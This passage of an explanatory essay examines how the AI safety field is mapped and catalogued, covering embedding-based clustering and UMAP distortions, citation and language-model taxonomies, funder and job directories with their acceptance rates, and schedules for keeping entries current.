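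For example, suppose five papers have one coordinate each, at 1, 2, 3, 10 and 11, and the two centers start at 1 and 2. The paper at 1 joins the first center and the other four join the second, which moves to their average, 6.5. The papers at 2 and 3 are now nearer to the first center, so they switch. The centers move to 2 and 10.5, and after that nothing changes. The final groups are {1, 2, 3} and {10, 11}, with *S* = 2.5.

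A common way to choose *k* is to try several values and find the point after which extra groups reduce *S* only slightly. In the example, *S* is 89.2 with one group, 2.5 with two and 1.0 with the best three. A graph of these values bends sharply at two, and this kind of bend gives the "elbow method" its name. Kirchner's team used this method and chose five groups.

However, k-means returns as many groups as the user requests, even if the points have no natural divisions. The bend in the graph is the only sign that a given number suits the data, and with real papers it is often gentle. Gamboni used HDBSCAN, which looks for dense patches and, unlike k-means, can leave points ungrouped. It found 153 clusters and left 49.57% of the papers unassigned. Gamboni thought poor settings were the most likely reason, but many papers may instead fall between topics.

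### Flattening the map with UMAP

People can't visualize 768 dimensions, so the team used UMAP, a projection method that places points with many coordinates on a flat page. McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) describe its two stages in *UMAP*. The program first builds a network that links each paper to its nearest neighbors, then searches for a flat arrangement that fits the network.

The user chooses the number of neighbors, *n*. Let ρ be the distance from a paper to its nearest neighbor. The weight of its link to a neighbor at distance *d* is

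*w* = exp(−(*d* − ρ) / σ).

The nearest neighbor gets a weight of 1, and the weights shrink toward 0 for neighbors further away. The program sets σ separately for each paper so that the paper's weights add up to log₂ *n*, which is about 8 for *n* = 250 neighbors.

Every paper gets this same total, whether it is in a crowded area or far from everything else. Even a paper far from its nearest neighbor has a link of weight 1 to that neighbor. The network therefore doesn't record how isolated each paper was.

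UMAP may assign the link between two papers a different weight in each direction, *p* and *q*. It combines them as *p* + *q* − *pq*, so weights of 0.5 and 0.2 become 0.6.

In the second stage, the program gives each pair of points a similarity *v* that falls with their distance *D* on the page:

*v* = 1 / (1 + *aD*²ᵇ).

The constants *a* and *b* depend on how tightly the user wants points packed, which McInnes and colleagues regard as mainly an aesthetic choice. The program then moves the points around to reduce the cross-entropy, a measure of how badly the similarities on the page match the weights in the network:

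*C* = sum over all pairs of [ *w* ln(*w*/*v*) + (1 − *w*) ln((1 − *w*)/(1 − *v*)) ].

The first part is large when strongly linked papers are far apart, and the second is large when unlinked papers are close together. Setting *a* and *b* to 1 for simplicity gives the following values.

| Distance on the page | Cost if the link has weight 1 | Cost if there is no link |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.6931 |
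| 3 | 2.30 | 0.1054 |
| 10 | 4.62 | 0.0100 |
| 20 | 5.99 | 0.0025 |

Moving two unlinked papers from distance 1 to distance 3 reduces UMAP's loss about 80 times as much as moving them from 10 to 20. Since the loss barely changes once unlinked papers are well apart, long distances on a UMAP map are mostly a by-product of getting the short ones right.

UMAP doesn't find the best possible arrangement. It works from random samples of pairs, so two runs give different maps. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) describes a test with 1,000 points that already lay on a flat ring. UMAP started from that layout, but its final layout had a higher loss (the error it is meant to minimize) than another flat layout did.

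### What the 2022 map showed

After skimming the articles in each group and looking at who had written most of them, Kirchner's team suggested five names.

| Cluster | What it is about |
|---|---|
| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment, usually trained by trial and error |
| Alignment foundations | Formal and conceptual groundwork for the field |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as a language model |
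| AI governance | Political, economic, military and ethical sides of the transition to advanced AI |
| Value alignment | Working out human preferences and keeping AI from acting against them |

The names are the team's own interpretation, and the distinction between tools and agents no longer fits well. In 2022, large language models were the standard example of a tool, but they now often work as agents.

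*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) uses the five clusters to organize its references on alignment. It lists adversarial training under both agent and tool alignment, which is reasonable for a topic, but k-means puts each article in exactly one cluster.

The finding most relevant to funders was that the alignment foundations cluster was largely disconnected from the more applied work on agents and tools. It contained most of the field's seminal work, but comparatively few researchers were producing most of it. The team concluded that foundations research was insular.

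The evidence for a gap on the map is weaker than it looks. Most foundations work appeared on the Alignment Forum, and the team had warned that forum formatting biases the embedding, so some of the distance may come from style. Papers that the first collection missed and the team added later also seemed to fill some of the space between foundations and agent alignment. The uneven output per researcher is better evidence of insularity, because counting articles doesn't depend on the embedding.

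The missing papers had already caused a more obvious error. The first version of the data showed alignment papers on arXiv declining in the most recent years while forum posts grew rapidly. The team was suspicious and found that many of the bibliographies it had used dated from 2020 or earlier and had not been updated since.

To find newer papers, the team trained a classifier to distinguish alignment articles from the other articles they cite. The team then used it to score every arXiv paper labeled cs.AI and added those that scored above 75%, a cutoff they chose by looking at the scores of forum posts and skimming papers. With these papers included, the decline turned into rapid growth. This probably still missed some papers, since the search excluded those labeled only cs.LG, and a classifier trained on older alignment articles may give low scores to new kinds of research.

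The team clustered the texts using all 768 dimensions, one of its members told a reader of the forum summary. The reader had thought that the team ran k-means on the two-dimensional map, and worried that this lost information, especially since one dimension seemed to track whether a text was academic or a forum post. The reader suggested using three to five dimensions. The team member replied that the slight overlap between clusters on the map showed that more dimensions had been used. K-means on a two-dimensional map assigns each point to the nearest center on that map, so the clusters can't overlap.

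The reply settles where the groups came from, but not whether style affected them, since the bias is already in the 768 numbers.

Another reader asked whether the clusters would change with the added papers. The team had repeated the projection and found the original clusters still in distinct regions. But it had not rerun k-means, and the maker agreed that the groups might look slightly different if it did.

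Some clusters on Gamboni's map were scattered across the page because the program had formed them in 37 dimensions. Gamboni considered clustering in two dimensions instead to get a clearer picture. That would produce tidy regions, but some of their borders would follow errors introduced by reducing the data to two dimensions.

### Four agendas on a flat page

Some of those errors are unavoidable with any projection. Suppose an embedding puts inoculation prompting, unlearning, steering and character training all the same distance apart. In three dimensions, they could sit at the corners of a pyramid with four equilateral faces. On a page, the largest of the six distances between them must be at least √2 (about 1.41) times the smallest.

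This is because any four points on a page include three that form an angle of at least 90°. If the points are the corners of a four-sided figure without a dent, the figure's angles add up to 360°, so at least one is 90° or more. If one point is inside the triangle formed by the others, the three angles around it add up to 360°, so at least one is 120° or more. If three points are on a line, the angle at the middle one is 180°.

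Call the corner with this angle *B*, the other two points *A* and *C*, and the smallest of the six distances *m*. With an angle of exactly 90°, Pythagoras gives *AC*² = *AB*² + *BC*², and a wider angle only makes *AC* longer. So

*AC*² ≥ *AB*² + *BC*² ≥ 2*m*², and therefore *AC* ≥ √2 × *m*.

A square is the best flat layout for four points that should all be the same distance apart. Its sides have length 1 and its diagonals 1.41, so two of the six pairs look 41% further apart than the rest. There are three ways to choose which pairs go on the diagonals, and the data doesn't favor any of them. One map could therefore show unlearning closer to steering than to character training, while an equally good map could show the reverse.

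The problem grows with the number of papers. *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (2026) repeats the rule that at most *d* + 1 points can all be the same distance from one another in *d* dimensions, so the limit is 769 points in the embedding and three on the page.

If *n* equally similar papers are drawn on a flat map with the closest two 1 apart, discs of diameter 1 centred on the papers don't overlap. If the longest distance between papers is *L*, the discs all fit in a shape at most *L* + 1 across. A circle has the largest area of any shape of that width, so *n* × π/4 ≤ π(*L* + 1)²/4, which gives *L* ≥ √*n* − 1. With 700 papers, the longest distance must be more than 25 times the shortest, even though all the papers are equally similar.

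t-SNE, an older projection that works much like UMAP, has a stranger solution. *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* proves that for four or more equally distant points, the arrangement with the lowest cost on a page puts all of them in the same spot. That keeps the distances equal, but nobody could read the map.

Some papers are more alike than others, but a map can make small differences look large. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that t-SNE can show clear clusters even when all the points are nearly the same distance apart. It also reports running UMAP on a biological dataset and on an altered copy in which all distances were almost equal. The two plots looked much the same, except that the clusters were in different positions.

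### Reading distance on a computed map

Biologists have tested these projections thoroughly because they use them to map cells by gene activity. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbors on the map with its 30 nearest in the full data. They measured the mismatch by Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with nothing in common. The distance averaged above 0.7. A cell with a distance of 0.7 has about 14 of its 30 neighbors in both lists.

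The maps preserved long distances less well. In groups of equally distant cells and groups of near neighbors, they increased the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest by a factor of 4 to 200. Groups of cells that were all close together and groups that were all far apart looked the same on the page. Chari and Pachter concluded that such maps are counterproductive even for exploring data.

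In *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) thought that conclusion went too far, though they agreed that the maps distort distances. In their tests, fewer than 40% of a cell's ten nearest neighbors on the map were among its ten nearest in the full data, but more than 90% were the same type of cell. They recommended using the maps to form hypotheses and then checking these in the full data.

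That seems the right rule for maps of research too, though the 90% figure is probably too optimistic for papers, because cells often fall into fairly distinct types, while Kirchner's team found a continuum between forum posts and arXiv papers. The closest thing to a test on AI papers is Gamboni's, in which the UMAP reduction got a trust score of 0.66. A score of 1 would mean that it had introduced no false neighbors. The 0.66 was for the 37-dimensional version, before the further reduction to two dimensions.

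A newcomer who likes a paper can reasonably try the dots around it, since a bad suggestion wastes only a few minutes. But papers with similar text can use different methods. A paper that proposes an oversight technique would probably appear near a paper that breaks it. Anyone with more at stake should check the nearest papers in the full embedding, which a mapmaker could easily list when a reader selects a dot.

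Visible groups deserve somewhat less trust, especially on small maps. McInnes and colleagues warn that UMAP can find structure in noise and that its approximations can give poor results with fewer than 500 items. The Shallow Review, with 70 or so agendas, and the AISafety.com map, with 312 entries, both have fewer. *A Large-Scale Sensitivity Analysis on Latent Embeddings and Dimensionality Reductions* (Atzberger, Cech and colleagues, 2024) examines how maps of text change with the collection, the settings and the random starting point. A mapmaker can run a simple version of this test by repeating the projection several times and keeping only the groups that reappear.

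Readers can infer very little from long distances on a map. *Ptolemy* (2026), which describes a map of data analyses made with a variant of UMAP, allows readers to conclude that two distant items are unrelated, but not that they are twice as unrelated as another pair. Even concluding that they are unrelated is risky for any single pair. Yet *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that people commonly interpret the distances between clusters on maps that don't preserve them.

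The axes have no inherent meaning. The quantity UMAP minimizes depends only on distances between points, so rotating or reflecting the map doesn't change it. Kirchner's team noticed that dates got later from the top right of its map to the bottom left. That suggests the field's vocabulary changed over time, but the direction of the trend on the map is arbitrary.

Empty space is the feature most likely to mislead donors. It may mean that nobody works on a topic, or it may result from missing papers or from UMAP pushing unlinked points apart. The partly filled gap beside foundations research shows how easily missing papers can leave an area empty. Kirchner's team hoped that comparing its map with other overviews would help funders identify neglected areas. An empty area is a reason to run a search, but it would be a mistake to fund work because of the gap alone.

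Mapmakers can warn readers about this in a sentence or two. A note on Oscar Barrera's map of papers from an American institute for AI and physics says that local neighborhoods are trustworthy but long distances are only approximate.

### Adding citations

The Map of Science, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), uses citations as well as text. According to ETO's *Documentation*, the map sorts hundreds of millions of publications into nearly 92,000 clusters, each shown as one dot. Clusters tend to be closer together if their papers cite each other more often or have more similar titles and abstracts. Two papers with different vocabularies can therefore be placed close together if one cites the other. But citations have their own biases, because new papers have few of them and researchers tend to cite people they know.

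The layout program uses randomness, so ETO produces several layouts and uses the one that differs least from the others. This avoids publishing an outlier, though it can't remove an error that all the layouts share. ETO says that representing the distances exactly would take thousands of dimensions, one for each cluster.

The map's AI safety filter selects every cluster in which at least 10% of the articles from the past five years are relevant, so up to 90% of a selected cluster's recent articles may be about something else. The map leaves out papers available only in journals based in China. Its sources are mainly articles, preprints and conference papers, while most foundations research was posted on a forum, so it would be little help in finding out whether that research is really isolated.

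Even when papers are placed by their citations, one subject can end up in many places. In ETO's *Who cares about trust?*, Autumn Toney and Emelia Probasco searched for research on trustworthy AI, which overlaps with AI safety. They found 18 clusters in which at least a quarter of the articles matched their keywords. Those clusters contained 29,858 articles over five years, and the researchers expected there to be more relevant work elsewhere on the map.

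### Grouping with language models

A language model can read the papers and suggest topics, which avoids some of the problems with embeddings. The *AI Alignment Research Graph*, which won a hackathon in August 2024, uses a language model to divide papers into topics and subtopics. Readers can search for a paper or click on a topic for a summary. Links between topics are easier to interpret than distances, because a reader can see whether two topics are linked.

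The project's code page shows that the tool is unfinished. Its to-do list includes running the grouping program on the entire source. The program that explores the data keeps only arXiv papers, so it discards the dataset's forum posts, which limits the benefit of including them.

The same team's later *AI Safety Pipeline & Visualisation* goes back to embeddings, using a newer version of SPECTER. It offers three clustering methods and labels the clusters automatically. It can identify AI safety papers by comparing each paper with the average embedding of known safety papers. This is quick, but it probably works best for papers near the middle of the field. A paper on the theory of counterfactuals might be far from the average even if everyone in the field would call it safety research.

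TRecursive, a site described in *LLM taxonomy generator for research*, builds a tree of topics instead. One language model proposes categories for AI safety, and another sorts a sample of papers into them. The program scores the result, and the first model proposes new categories, usually up to six times. The program then sorts all the papers into the best-scoring set and repeats the process inside each category until the categories are small enough. From about 3,200 papers it produced 515 topics, roughly six papers per topic.

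The score adds up five things, in order of importance: the share of papers that fit only one category, the share that fit any category, four language models' ratings of how helpful the categories are, whether overview papers exist for them, and how evenly the papers are distributed. Because of the first, the method is likely to choose categories with little overlap. The last favors branches of similar size, but the real field is very uneven, so a branch's size on this tree is partly a product of the scoring.

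The maker says the relationship between a topic and its parent is "unknown", because the model may divide a topic in any way that helps to sort papers. One branch might contain methods and the next risks. Mallah's 2017 tree also mixed different kinds of relationship, but he often explained his choices.

TRecursive's cross-links come from a program that embeds each topic's description and finds similar topics elsewhere in the tree. About 30% of topics have at least one such link. These links can only indicate similarity. Comparing descriptions can't show that goal stability is a prerequisite for corrigibility, as Mallah's link does.

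Language models also make odd judgments when they label clusters. Gamboni gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the ten papers nearest the center of each cluster and asked for a label and a score for relevance to AI safety. It gave 0.80 to a cluster on diagnosing heart disease from electrical recordings, the same score it gave one on estimating uncertainty in neural networks. Today's models would probably do better, but someone who knows the field could check 153 labels in an afternoon.

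The Shallow Review team tried automatic clustering in 2025 and rejected it. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety doesn't explain what was wrong with the results. The team also asked a language model to revise its list of agendas to fit the papers, and was again disappointed. Part of the difficulty may be that an agenda, as the team defines it, can rest on shared methods, shared aims or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators", and titles and abstracts reveal little about who works with whom. The team kept its tree but was still considering specialized embeddings and t-SNE for later editions.

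## Listing funders, programs and communities for people who need them

People usually open a directory to find something to apply for, join or fund. A visual map can leave the details to linked websites, but a directory entry needs to include practical details, such as who may apply, how much money is available, when the deadline is and how long a decision takes. Without them, readers may write applications that have no chance of succeeding.

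Manifund's *Find funding, fast* lists each program's size, scope, due date and place to apply, which is enough for a reader to decide in ten seconds whether to click. For example, the entry for Leo Gao's microgrants gives a size of $10,000, a scope of mainly alignment, rolling applications and a link to a document.

### The lists on AISafety.com

AISafety.com has separate lists of funders, events, training programs, communities, courses, advisors and jobs. The table gives the fields and filters in the *Funding*, *Self-study* and *Jobs* lists.

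| List | Fields beside the name and description | Filters |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Type, accepting applications | Recipient type, accepting applications, type |
| Self-study | Category, creator | Category, type |
| Jobs | Employer, skill set, location, minimum experience, role type, date posted | Skill set, minimum experience, role type, work location |

The job list has the most useful fields, but its March 2026 version had no filter for subject. It needed one, because it included jobs outside AI safety, such as undercover investigator for an animal welfare group, consultant on lead exposure in Pakistan and scientist working on plant-based food. Perhaps the team had imported a broader job board and meant to narrow it down later.

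The course list has the opposite problem, since everything on it is relevant but a reader can't filter by length. Google DeepMind's course takes 75 minutes, while Harvard's is a full graduate course, and only some descriptions mention the length. Listing the hours required would probably help a newcomer more than naming the course's creator.

The events and training page used to be little more than a set of embedded spreadsheets. *See all upcoming AI safety events and training programs* announces a 2026 redesign that gave events and programs separate pages and added how much experience each one requires and its cost or stipend. The team also added a list of recurring programs, so people who find every program closed can see which ones are likely to open again and plan around them.

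The advisor list began in January 2025 with 14 people who offer calls to newcomers. According to *14 AI safety advisors you can speak to*, advisors register through a form, and callers can leave reviews, which help the team decide whom to include and in what order. One commenter offered to talk to anyone from, or on their way to, Australia or New Zealand. An offer like that only works if the advisor's entry has a field for whom they will talk to.

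The same program can appear on two lists with different information. In March 2026, the job list gave a location (the United States) and a minimum level of experience for a call for proposals from the foundation Schmidt Sciences, but no deadline or amount. The funding list gave a maximum of $5 million and a deadline of 17 May, but no location or experience level. An applicant needed both entries to get all four details, but would have needed only one if the lists had shared a single record.

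### A map where distance means distance

*Communities* (2026) lists each group's platform (such as Discord, Slack or "Local"), its level of activity, and whether AI safety is its main focus or only part of it. Some listed groups are inactive, including those in Auckland and Munich. Including them makes sense if they are correctly labeled as inactive, because someone who moves to Auckland might want to find the old organizers and restart the group.

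At least 18 entries, nearly all of them student groups, are marked "(no website)". The question of whether to list such groups came up at an earlier directory, *AISafety.community*, when a reader offered about 40 university groups, most of which had no public presence online. Listing them is right because a student at the University of Nigeria has no other easy way to learn that a group exists there. But the student still can't join unless the entry gives an email address or a meeting place.

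The page also has an interactive map of more than 100 in-person communities. The team hoped it would help newcomers find their nearest group, help established members meet people when they travel, and show how communities are spread around the world. Positions on this map show geographic location, unlike those on the maps of organizations and papers.

Most interactive web maps use the Mercator projection, which stretches distances at latitude φ by a factor of 1 / cos φ. If this map uses it, 100 kilometers near Helsinki, at about 60° north, look twice as long as 100 kilometers in Singapore, because cos 60° is 0.5. This won't matter to someone looking for a group in their own city.

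As on the map of organizations, the number of markers doesn't indicate the number of people. A national group such as AI Safety India also needs a marker somewhere, so a reader a thousand kilometers away could wrongly conclude that it isn't for them. One visitor reported that the map wouldn't load, possibly because of their browser. The searchable list below it still worked.

### One funder in full

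The Foresight Institute is a nonprofit with hubs in San Francisco and Berlin. The entry below combines the 2025 terms from its *Secure AI Grant* page with details of its 2026 call from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Who should apply | People who will work in person at the San Francisco or Berlin hub (a strong preference) | Manifund |
| Work funded | Local computing, coordination and accountability, science that relies on AI | Manifund |
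| Amount | Typically $30,000 to $100,000, more for the right project | Manifund |
| Overhead | Up to 10% of direct research costs | Foresight Institute |
| Payment | Sometimes in installments, for long or expensive projects | Foresight Institute |
| Obligations | Brief progress reports; all work must be open source | Both |
| Deadline | 31 October 2026, 23:59 Pacific time | Manifund |
| Time to decision | About three months after the deadline | Manifund |
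| Open now | No, and no new round announced | Manifund |
| Date checked | 1 November 2026 | Manifund |

The first row would save the most time. AISafety.com's March 2026 entry describes Foresight's program as offering funding, a community hub and local computing in San Francisco or Berlin. A researcher in Toronto could easily assume the hub is optional and spend a week on a proposal that Foresight would probably reject.

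The time to decision matters nearly as much, because someone who applied on the last day should expect an answer around the end of January 2027, too late if their savings run out at Christmas. Grant amounts have also changed. In 2025, they typically ranged from $10,000 to over $300,000, so an applicant relying on the old page might ask for three times what Foresight now usually gives.

With other funders too, applicants need to know more than whether applications are open. In March 2026, AISafety.com listed Macroscopic, a Swiss funder, as accepting applications on a rolling basis. Anyone can email a proposal, but Manifund warns that Macroscopic finds most of its grants through its own research and doesn't respond to most proposals. The Mercor AI Safety Fund also takes rolling applications, but only from people in the United States or the United Kingdom, and it pays their institutions, which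 rules out independent researchers.

Payment terms can rule people out too. The UK government's AI Security Institute promises Challenge Fund applicants a decision within four weeks of a full application, which is quick for a government, but it pays monthly in arrears, after the grantee has reported on milestones. A university can cover the costs until then, but a small nonprofit with no reserves may be unable to start. The institute considers one advance payment in exceptional circumstances, so such a nonprofit should ask about it before writing the proposal.

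### Publishing approval rates

A reader of the AISafety.com team's posts suggested adding a field for the percentage of applications each funder approved in the past year, updated at least annually. The reader argued that most people considering becoming researchers worry a lot about whether they can get funded, so this figure would help them decide.

The site's maintainer added the idea to the feedback database, but wondered whether it might discourage people if the rates were lower than they expected. The reader replied that they had talked to a fair number of people, often software engineers with financial responsibilities, who wanted to contribute but didn't feel safe making the move without some idea of their chances. The reader couldn't remember meeting anyone who was overconfident about getting funding, but admitted this was only their own sample. The maintainer recorded that as well.

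The funding list still had no such field in March 2026, but figures for a few funders have since appeared elsewhere, and some are low. Manifund reports that grantmaking.ai, a funding platform it houses, gave its first $1 million to 33 of 581 applicants, or 5.7%. The Corrigibility Research Fund's first round funded eight of more than 100 applicants. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* mentions over 100 proposals but doesn't give the acceptance rate, which readers have to work out by counting the grantees.

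The highest figure comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz. SFF reports that over 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant, a faster grant that about 40 people can approve from their own budgets. Receiving one also guarantees an applicant a place in the round, so the figure mostly reflects how applications come to be evaluated. A new applicant's chance of getting money could be far lower.

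The success rate for grant applications depends on which applications are counted. At grantmaking.ai, 5.7% of all applications got money. Reviewers screened out 143 applications, and excluding those raises the rate to 7.5% (33 of 438). Reviewers also endorsed 91 applications, and if all the winners were among them, 36% of endorsed applications got money. A strong applicant who saw only the 5.7% figure would be too pessimistic about their chances.

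The platform also had only $1 million to spend. At the average grant of about $30,000, funding all 581 applicants would have cost $17.6 million, so the platform would have had to reject most of them however good they were.

An applicant can also try several funders. With a 5.7% chance at each of five, and if the decisions were independent, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − (1 − 0.057)⁵ ≈ 25%.

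The decisions aren't independent, because a weak proposal is weak at every fund and the same people advise several funds. A typical applicant's true chance is therefore probably lower than 25%, but that estimate is still more useful to an engineer with a mortgage than no estimate.

The maintainer's worry is reasonable, because low acceptance rates would discourage some people who should apply. But they would also stop others from quitting their jobs before securing funding, and those people have more to lose. A directory should therefore explain the rates rather than leave them out, by publishing the number of applications and grants, the date of the round, and the share of applications that passed the first screening.

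A listing should also say how long an application takes, since a low chance of success matters less when applying is quick. BlueDot Impact, a training organization that began making grants at scale in 2026, estimates that its Rapid Grants application takes 15 minutes, and it decides in five days on average. It had made 1,276 grants by 1 November 2026, but outsiders can't work out the acceptance rate without the number of applications.

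### Other directories

The main alternatives to AISafety.com serve narrower groups of readers.

Manifund wrote its bulletin for people who want to get funding, donate or work in grantmaking. It has long profiles of 13 funders, with their staff numbers, recent changes and ways to get involved. The "Not included" section is also useful to applicants because it describes a dozen more, including Mercor and Foresight.

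*An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)*, by plex, describes what funders are like to deal with, which neither list records. It praises the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund for speed and responsiveness but warns that the fund concentrates on emergency money rather than continuing support. It praises the Long-Term Future Fund's taste but criticizes it for responding slowly and, more recently, for not giving away much money. The bulletin's figures support the last point, since the fund gave $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025.

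A review like this is valuable because applicants rarely criticize funders in public. But its author, plex, has interests too. The review mentions complaints about SFF's late announcements, but says the delays didn't much affect projects plex had raised money for. AISafety.com, which plex founded, runs on about $100,000 a year from SFF, according to the site's *About us* page. The home page, *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*, features SFF as the best funder for medium to large projects. That may well be good advice, but the site should disclose the connection beside the recommendation.

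*The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025) describes, for donors, organizations that Zvi Mowshowitz thinks are doing good work, based on his three turns as a recommender for SFF. He has seen far more applications than an ordinary donor could, but the selection reflects his judgment and who applied to that one fund.

The 80,000 Hours job board counts only safety, policy and security roles at AI companies. In August 2026 it showed 28 such roles each at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It also marks employers that sponsor visas, which may be the most important fact in the entry for an applicant who would have to move abroad. AISafety.com's job list has no field for visa sponsorship.

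An older database covers more than 130 organizations relevant to long-term and existential risk, including many unrelated to AI. Readers can filter it by cause and type of work. Its maker compiled it quickly, partly from memory, and later admitted updating it slowly.

| Directory | Main readers | Maintainer | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISafety.com | Newcomers, then everyone else | 1.25 paid staff and volunteers | Active, with a redesign in 2026 |
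| AI Safety Funder Bulletin | Applicants, donors, grantmakers | Manifund | Updated 1 November 2026 |
| plex's review | Applicants and donors | One person | Partly out of date since the Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026 |
| The Big Nonprofits Post | Donors | One person | Second edition, 2025 |
| 80,000 Hours job board | Job seekers | A careers organization | Active in August 2026 |
| Database of long-term risk organizations | Researchers and job seekers | One person | Additions waiting in a comment thread |

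### One hub or several lists

A central directory is better for readers who don't yet know what they need. A software engineer curious about AI safety might end up with a course, a local group, an advisor or a grant, and without a central directory would have to know about four specialized sites before choosing. It can also share records between its lists, as AISafety.com could have done with the Schmidt Sciences call.

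Specialized directories are better for readers with a specific decision to make. Someone who needs $50,000 by March will learn more from Manifund's 13 profiles than from 61 short descriptions. AISafety.com's small team would struggle to write such detailed profiles for every funder while also covering courses, jobs and communities. For most subjects, the best arrangement is probably a short entry in the hub with a link to a more detailed source.

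A new list is worth making when people keep asking the same question. AI Safety Support kept a private list of training programs for its free career coaching calls before there was a public directory, according to *Announcing aisafety.training*. AISafety.com added its page for founders largely because Ryan Kidd of MATS kept sending the same links to would-be founders, according to *Resources for starting and growing an AI safety org*.

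Copying an existing list is harder to justify. BAISH, the AI safety group in Buenos Aires, put a version of AISafety.com's course list on its own site as *Learning Resources* (2025). In May 2026, the page was still dated 22 October 2025. The group could add what AISafety.com lacks, such as Spanish descriptions or courses its own members recommend, and link to the original for everything else.

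## Keeping entries current

An entry is stale when its description, status or link is no longer correct. This happens when an organization changes and nobody notices. A copied list also becomes outdated as soon as someone corrects the original.

The AISafety.com map of 25 March 2026 records many changes. Open Philanthropy had become Coefficient Giving. David Krueger's research group had moved from Cambridge to Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had shifted its focus from technical research to policy and public outreach. AI Safety Support now mostly hosted a long list of links.

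Some outdated entries do more harm than others. If an entry gives an old name, a reader can find the new one with a quick search. But in spring 2026 the funding list showed the Long-Term Future Fund as accepting applications on a rolling basis, and the fund closed in August. Anyone who relied on a saved copy of the list after that could have spent days on a proposal that nobody would read.

### Four entries from March 2026

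The March map described Ought as a "product-driven research lab" that had built Elicit, the AI research assistant. That description was about two and a half years out of date. When Ought announced Elicit's spin-off in September 2023, its board expected Ought's operations to be "minimal for the next few years", though Ought might resume its activities if Elicit did well and returned profits to its investors (Ought, 2023). Elicit, which reported over 200,000 users a month after the spin-off, had no entry of its own.

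Ought hasn't closed, though. A commenter on *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*, a friend of Elicit's founders, estimated that Ought had received $8 million in cash for its Elicit shares and had recently given perhaps $1 million to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong. If that is right, Ought now has more in common with the funders on the map than with the research labs.

The entry for the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), which makes forecasting tools, said that it "conducts research and builds software". That became untrue later in the year, when the founder announced in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* a move to Google DeepMind that left QURI with no full-time employees. QURI will keep its main tools running but won't develop new software or do new research.

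*PrincInt PIBBSS opportunities* explains that the organization behind the PIBBSS Fellowship is now called Principles of Intelligence, but the fellowship has kept its name, so the map's description was still right. The link may need updating, because an old link works only as long as somebody keeps the old address or redirects it. *Apply to the 2025 PIBBSS summer research fellowship* directed applicants to the old PIBBSS website, while *Apply to the inaugural PIBBSS winter research fellowship*, from 2026, directs them to the Principles of Intelligence site.

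The last of the four is AI Watch. Its entry on the map described it as a database "tracking" people and organizations, even though Rice's data stop in May 2023. The entry needed a note like those on the three inactive blogs.

Four entries are too few to estimate how much of the map is stale, and Ought's was obviously likely to be. But they show that checking for broken links isn't enough, because a website can stay online after the work it describes has ended. A link check would also miss the abandoned sites that the MATS contractor kept finding.

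### From news to sweeps

Until early 2025, the AISafety.com team mostly updated its lists when it happened to hear of a change. To avoid missing updates, Robertson (2025), in *Bryce Robertson's Quick takes*, announced a schedule of sweeps, which are checks of every entry in a database.

| Resource | Quick checks | Full sweep or review |
|---|---|---|
| Map | Broken links, monthly | Every 3 months |
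| Funders | Whether applications are open, every 2 weeks | Every 3 months |
| Events and training | New listings, twice a week; dates and deadlines, every 2 weeks | None listed |
| Communities | None listed | Every 3 months, and perhaps a request to organizers every 6 months |
| Volunteer projects | None listed | Every 3 months, with a request to owners of active projects every 6 months |
| Courses | None listed | Every 3 months |
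| Advisors | None listed | Every 3 months |
| Donation guide | Broken links, every 3 months | Every 6 months |
| Jobs | Automatic updates from the 80,000 Hours database | None listed |

Robertson calls this the minimum, because the team still makes changes as soon as it learns of them. In forum threads, for example, he told the founders of Trajectory Labs, a Toronto office for AI safety, that he had added it to the map, and told a relaunched advising service that he had updated its status. This works better for openings than for closures, since people who start something usually want others to know.

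Readers can also report changes. According to *About us*, each list has a button for suggesting a new entry, and there is another button for corrections.

Each page already had a "last updated" date, but one reader of the schedule noticed it only by accident, when they were about to suggest adding one. The reader recommended putting the date at the top because otherwise nobody would know that the lists were current, and the team moved it to just below the page titles. By spring 2026, the home page, *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*, also showed how recently the team had updated each resource. The map's last update was five days old at the time.

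Readers can trust that date too much, because it shows when someone last changed the page, and that change may have been to a single entry. The outdated description of Ought was on a page dated 25 March 2026. Failure First avoids this problem by dating each entry separately.

The schedule called for about three full sweeps between the map's redesign in April 2025 and the March snapshot, but it didn't guarantee that every stale entry got fixed. The team may have skipped some sweeps, or someone may have looked at the Ought entry and thought it was accurate enough.

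### What a schedule buys

Suppose entries go stale at a rate of *r* per year and an editor corrects all of them every *T* years. At time *t* after a sweep, the chance that a given entry is still right is e^(−*rt*), so the chance that it is stale is 1 − e^(−*rt*). Averaging this from one sweep to the next gives

average stale share = 1 − (1 − e^(−*rT*)) / (*rT*).

The table uses an illustrative rate of *r* = 0.3, at which about 26% of entries go stale within a year if nobody corrects them. It also uses an assumed checking time of five minutes per entry, enough to open the website, look for recent news and reread the description. Checking all 312 entries on the map once would then take 26 hours.

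| Time between sweeps | Average stale share | Stale entries out of 312 | Hours per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1% | 4 | 312 |
| 3 months | 4% | 11 | 104 |
| 6 months | 7% | 22 | 52 |
| 1 year | 14% | 42 | 26 |
| 3 years | 34% | 106 | 9 |

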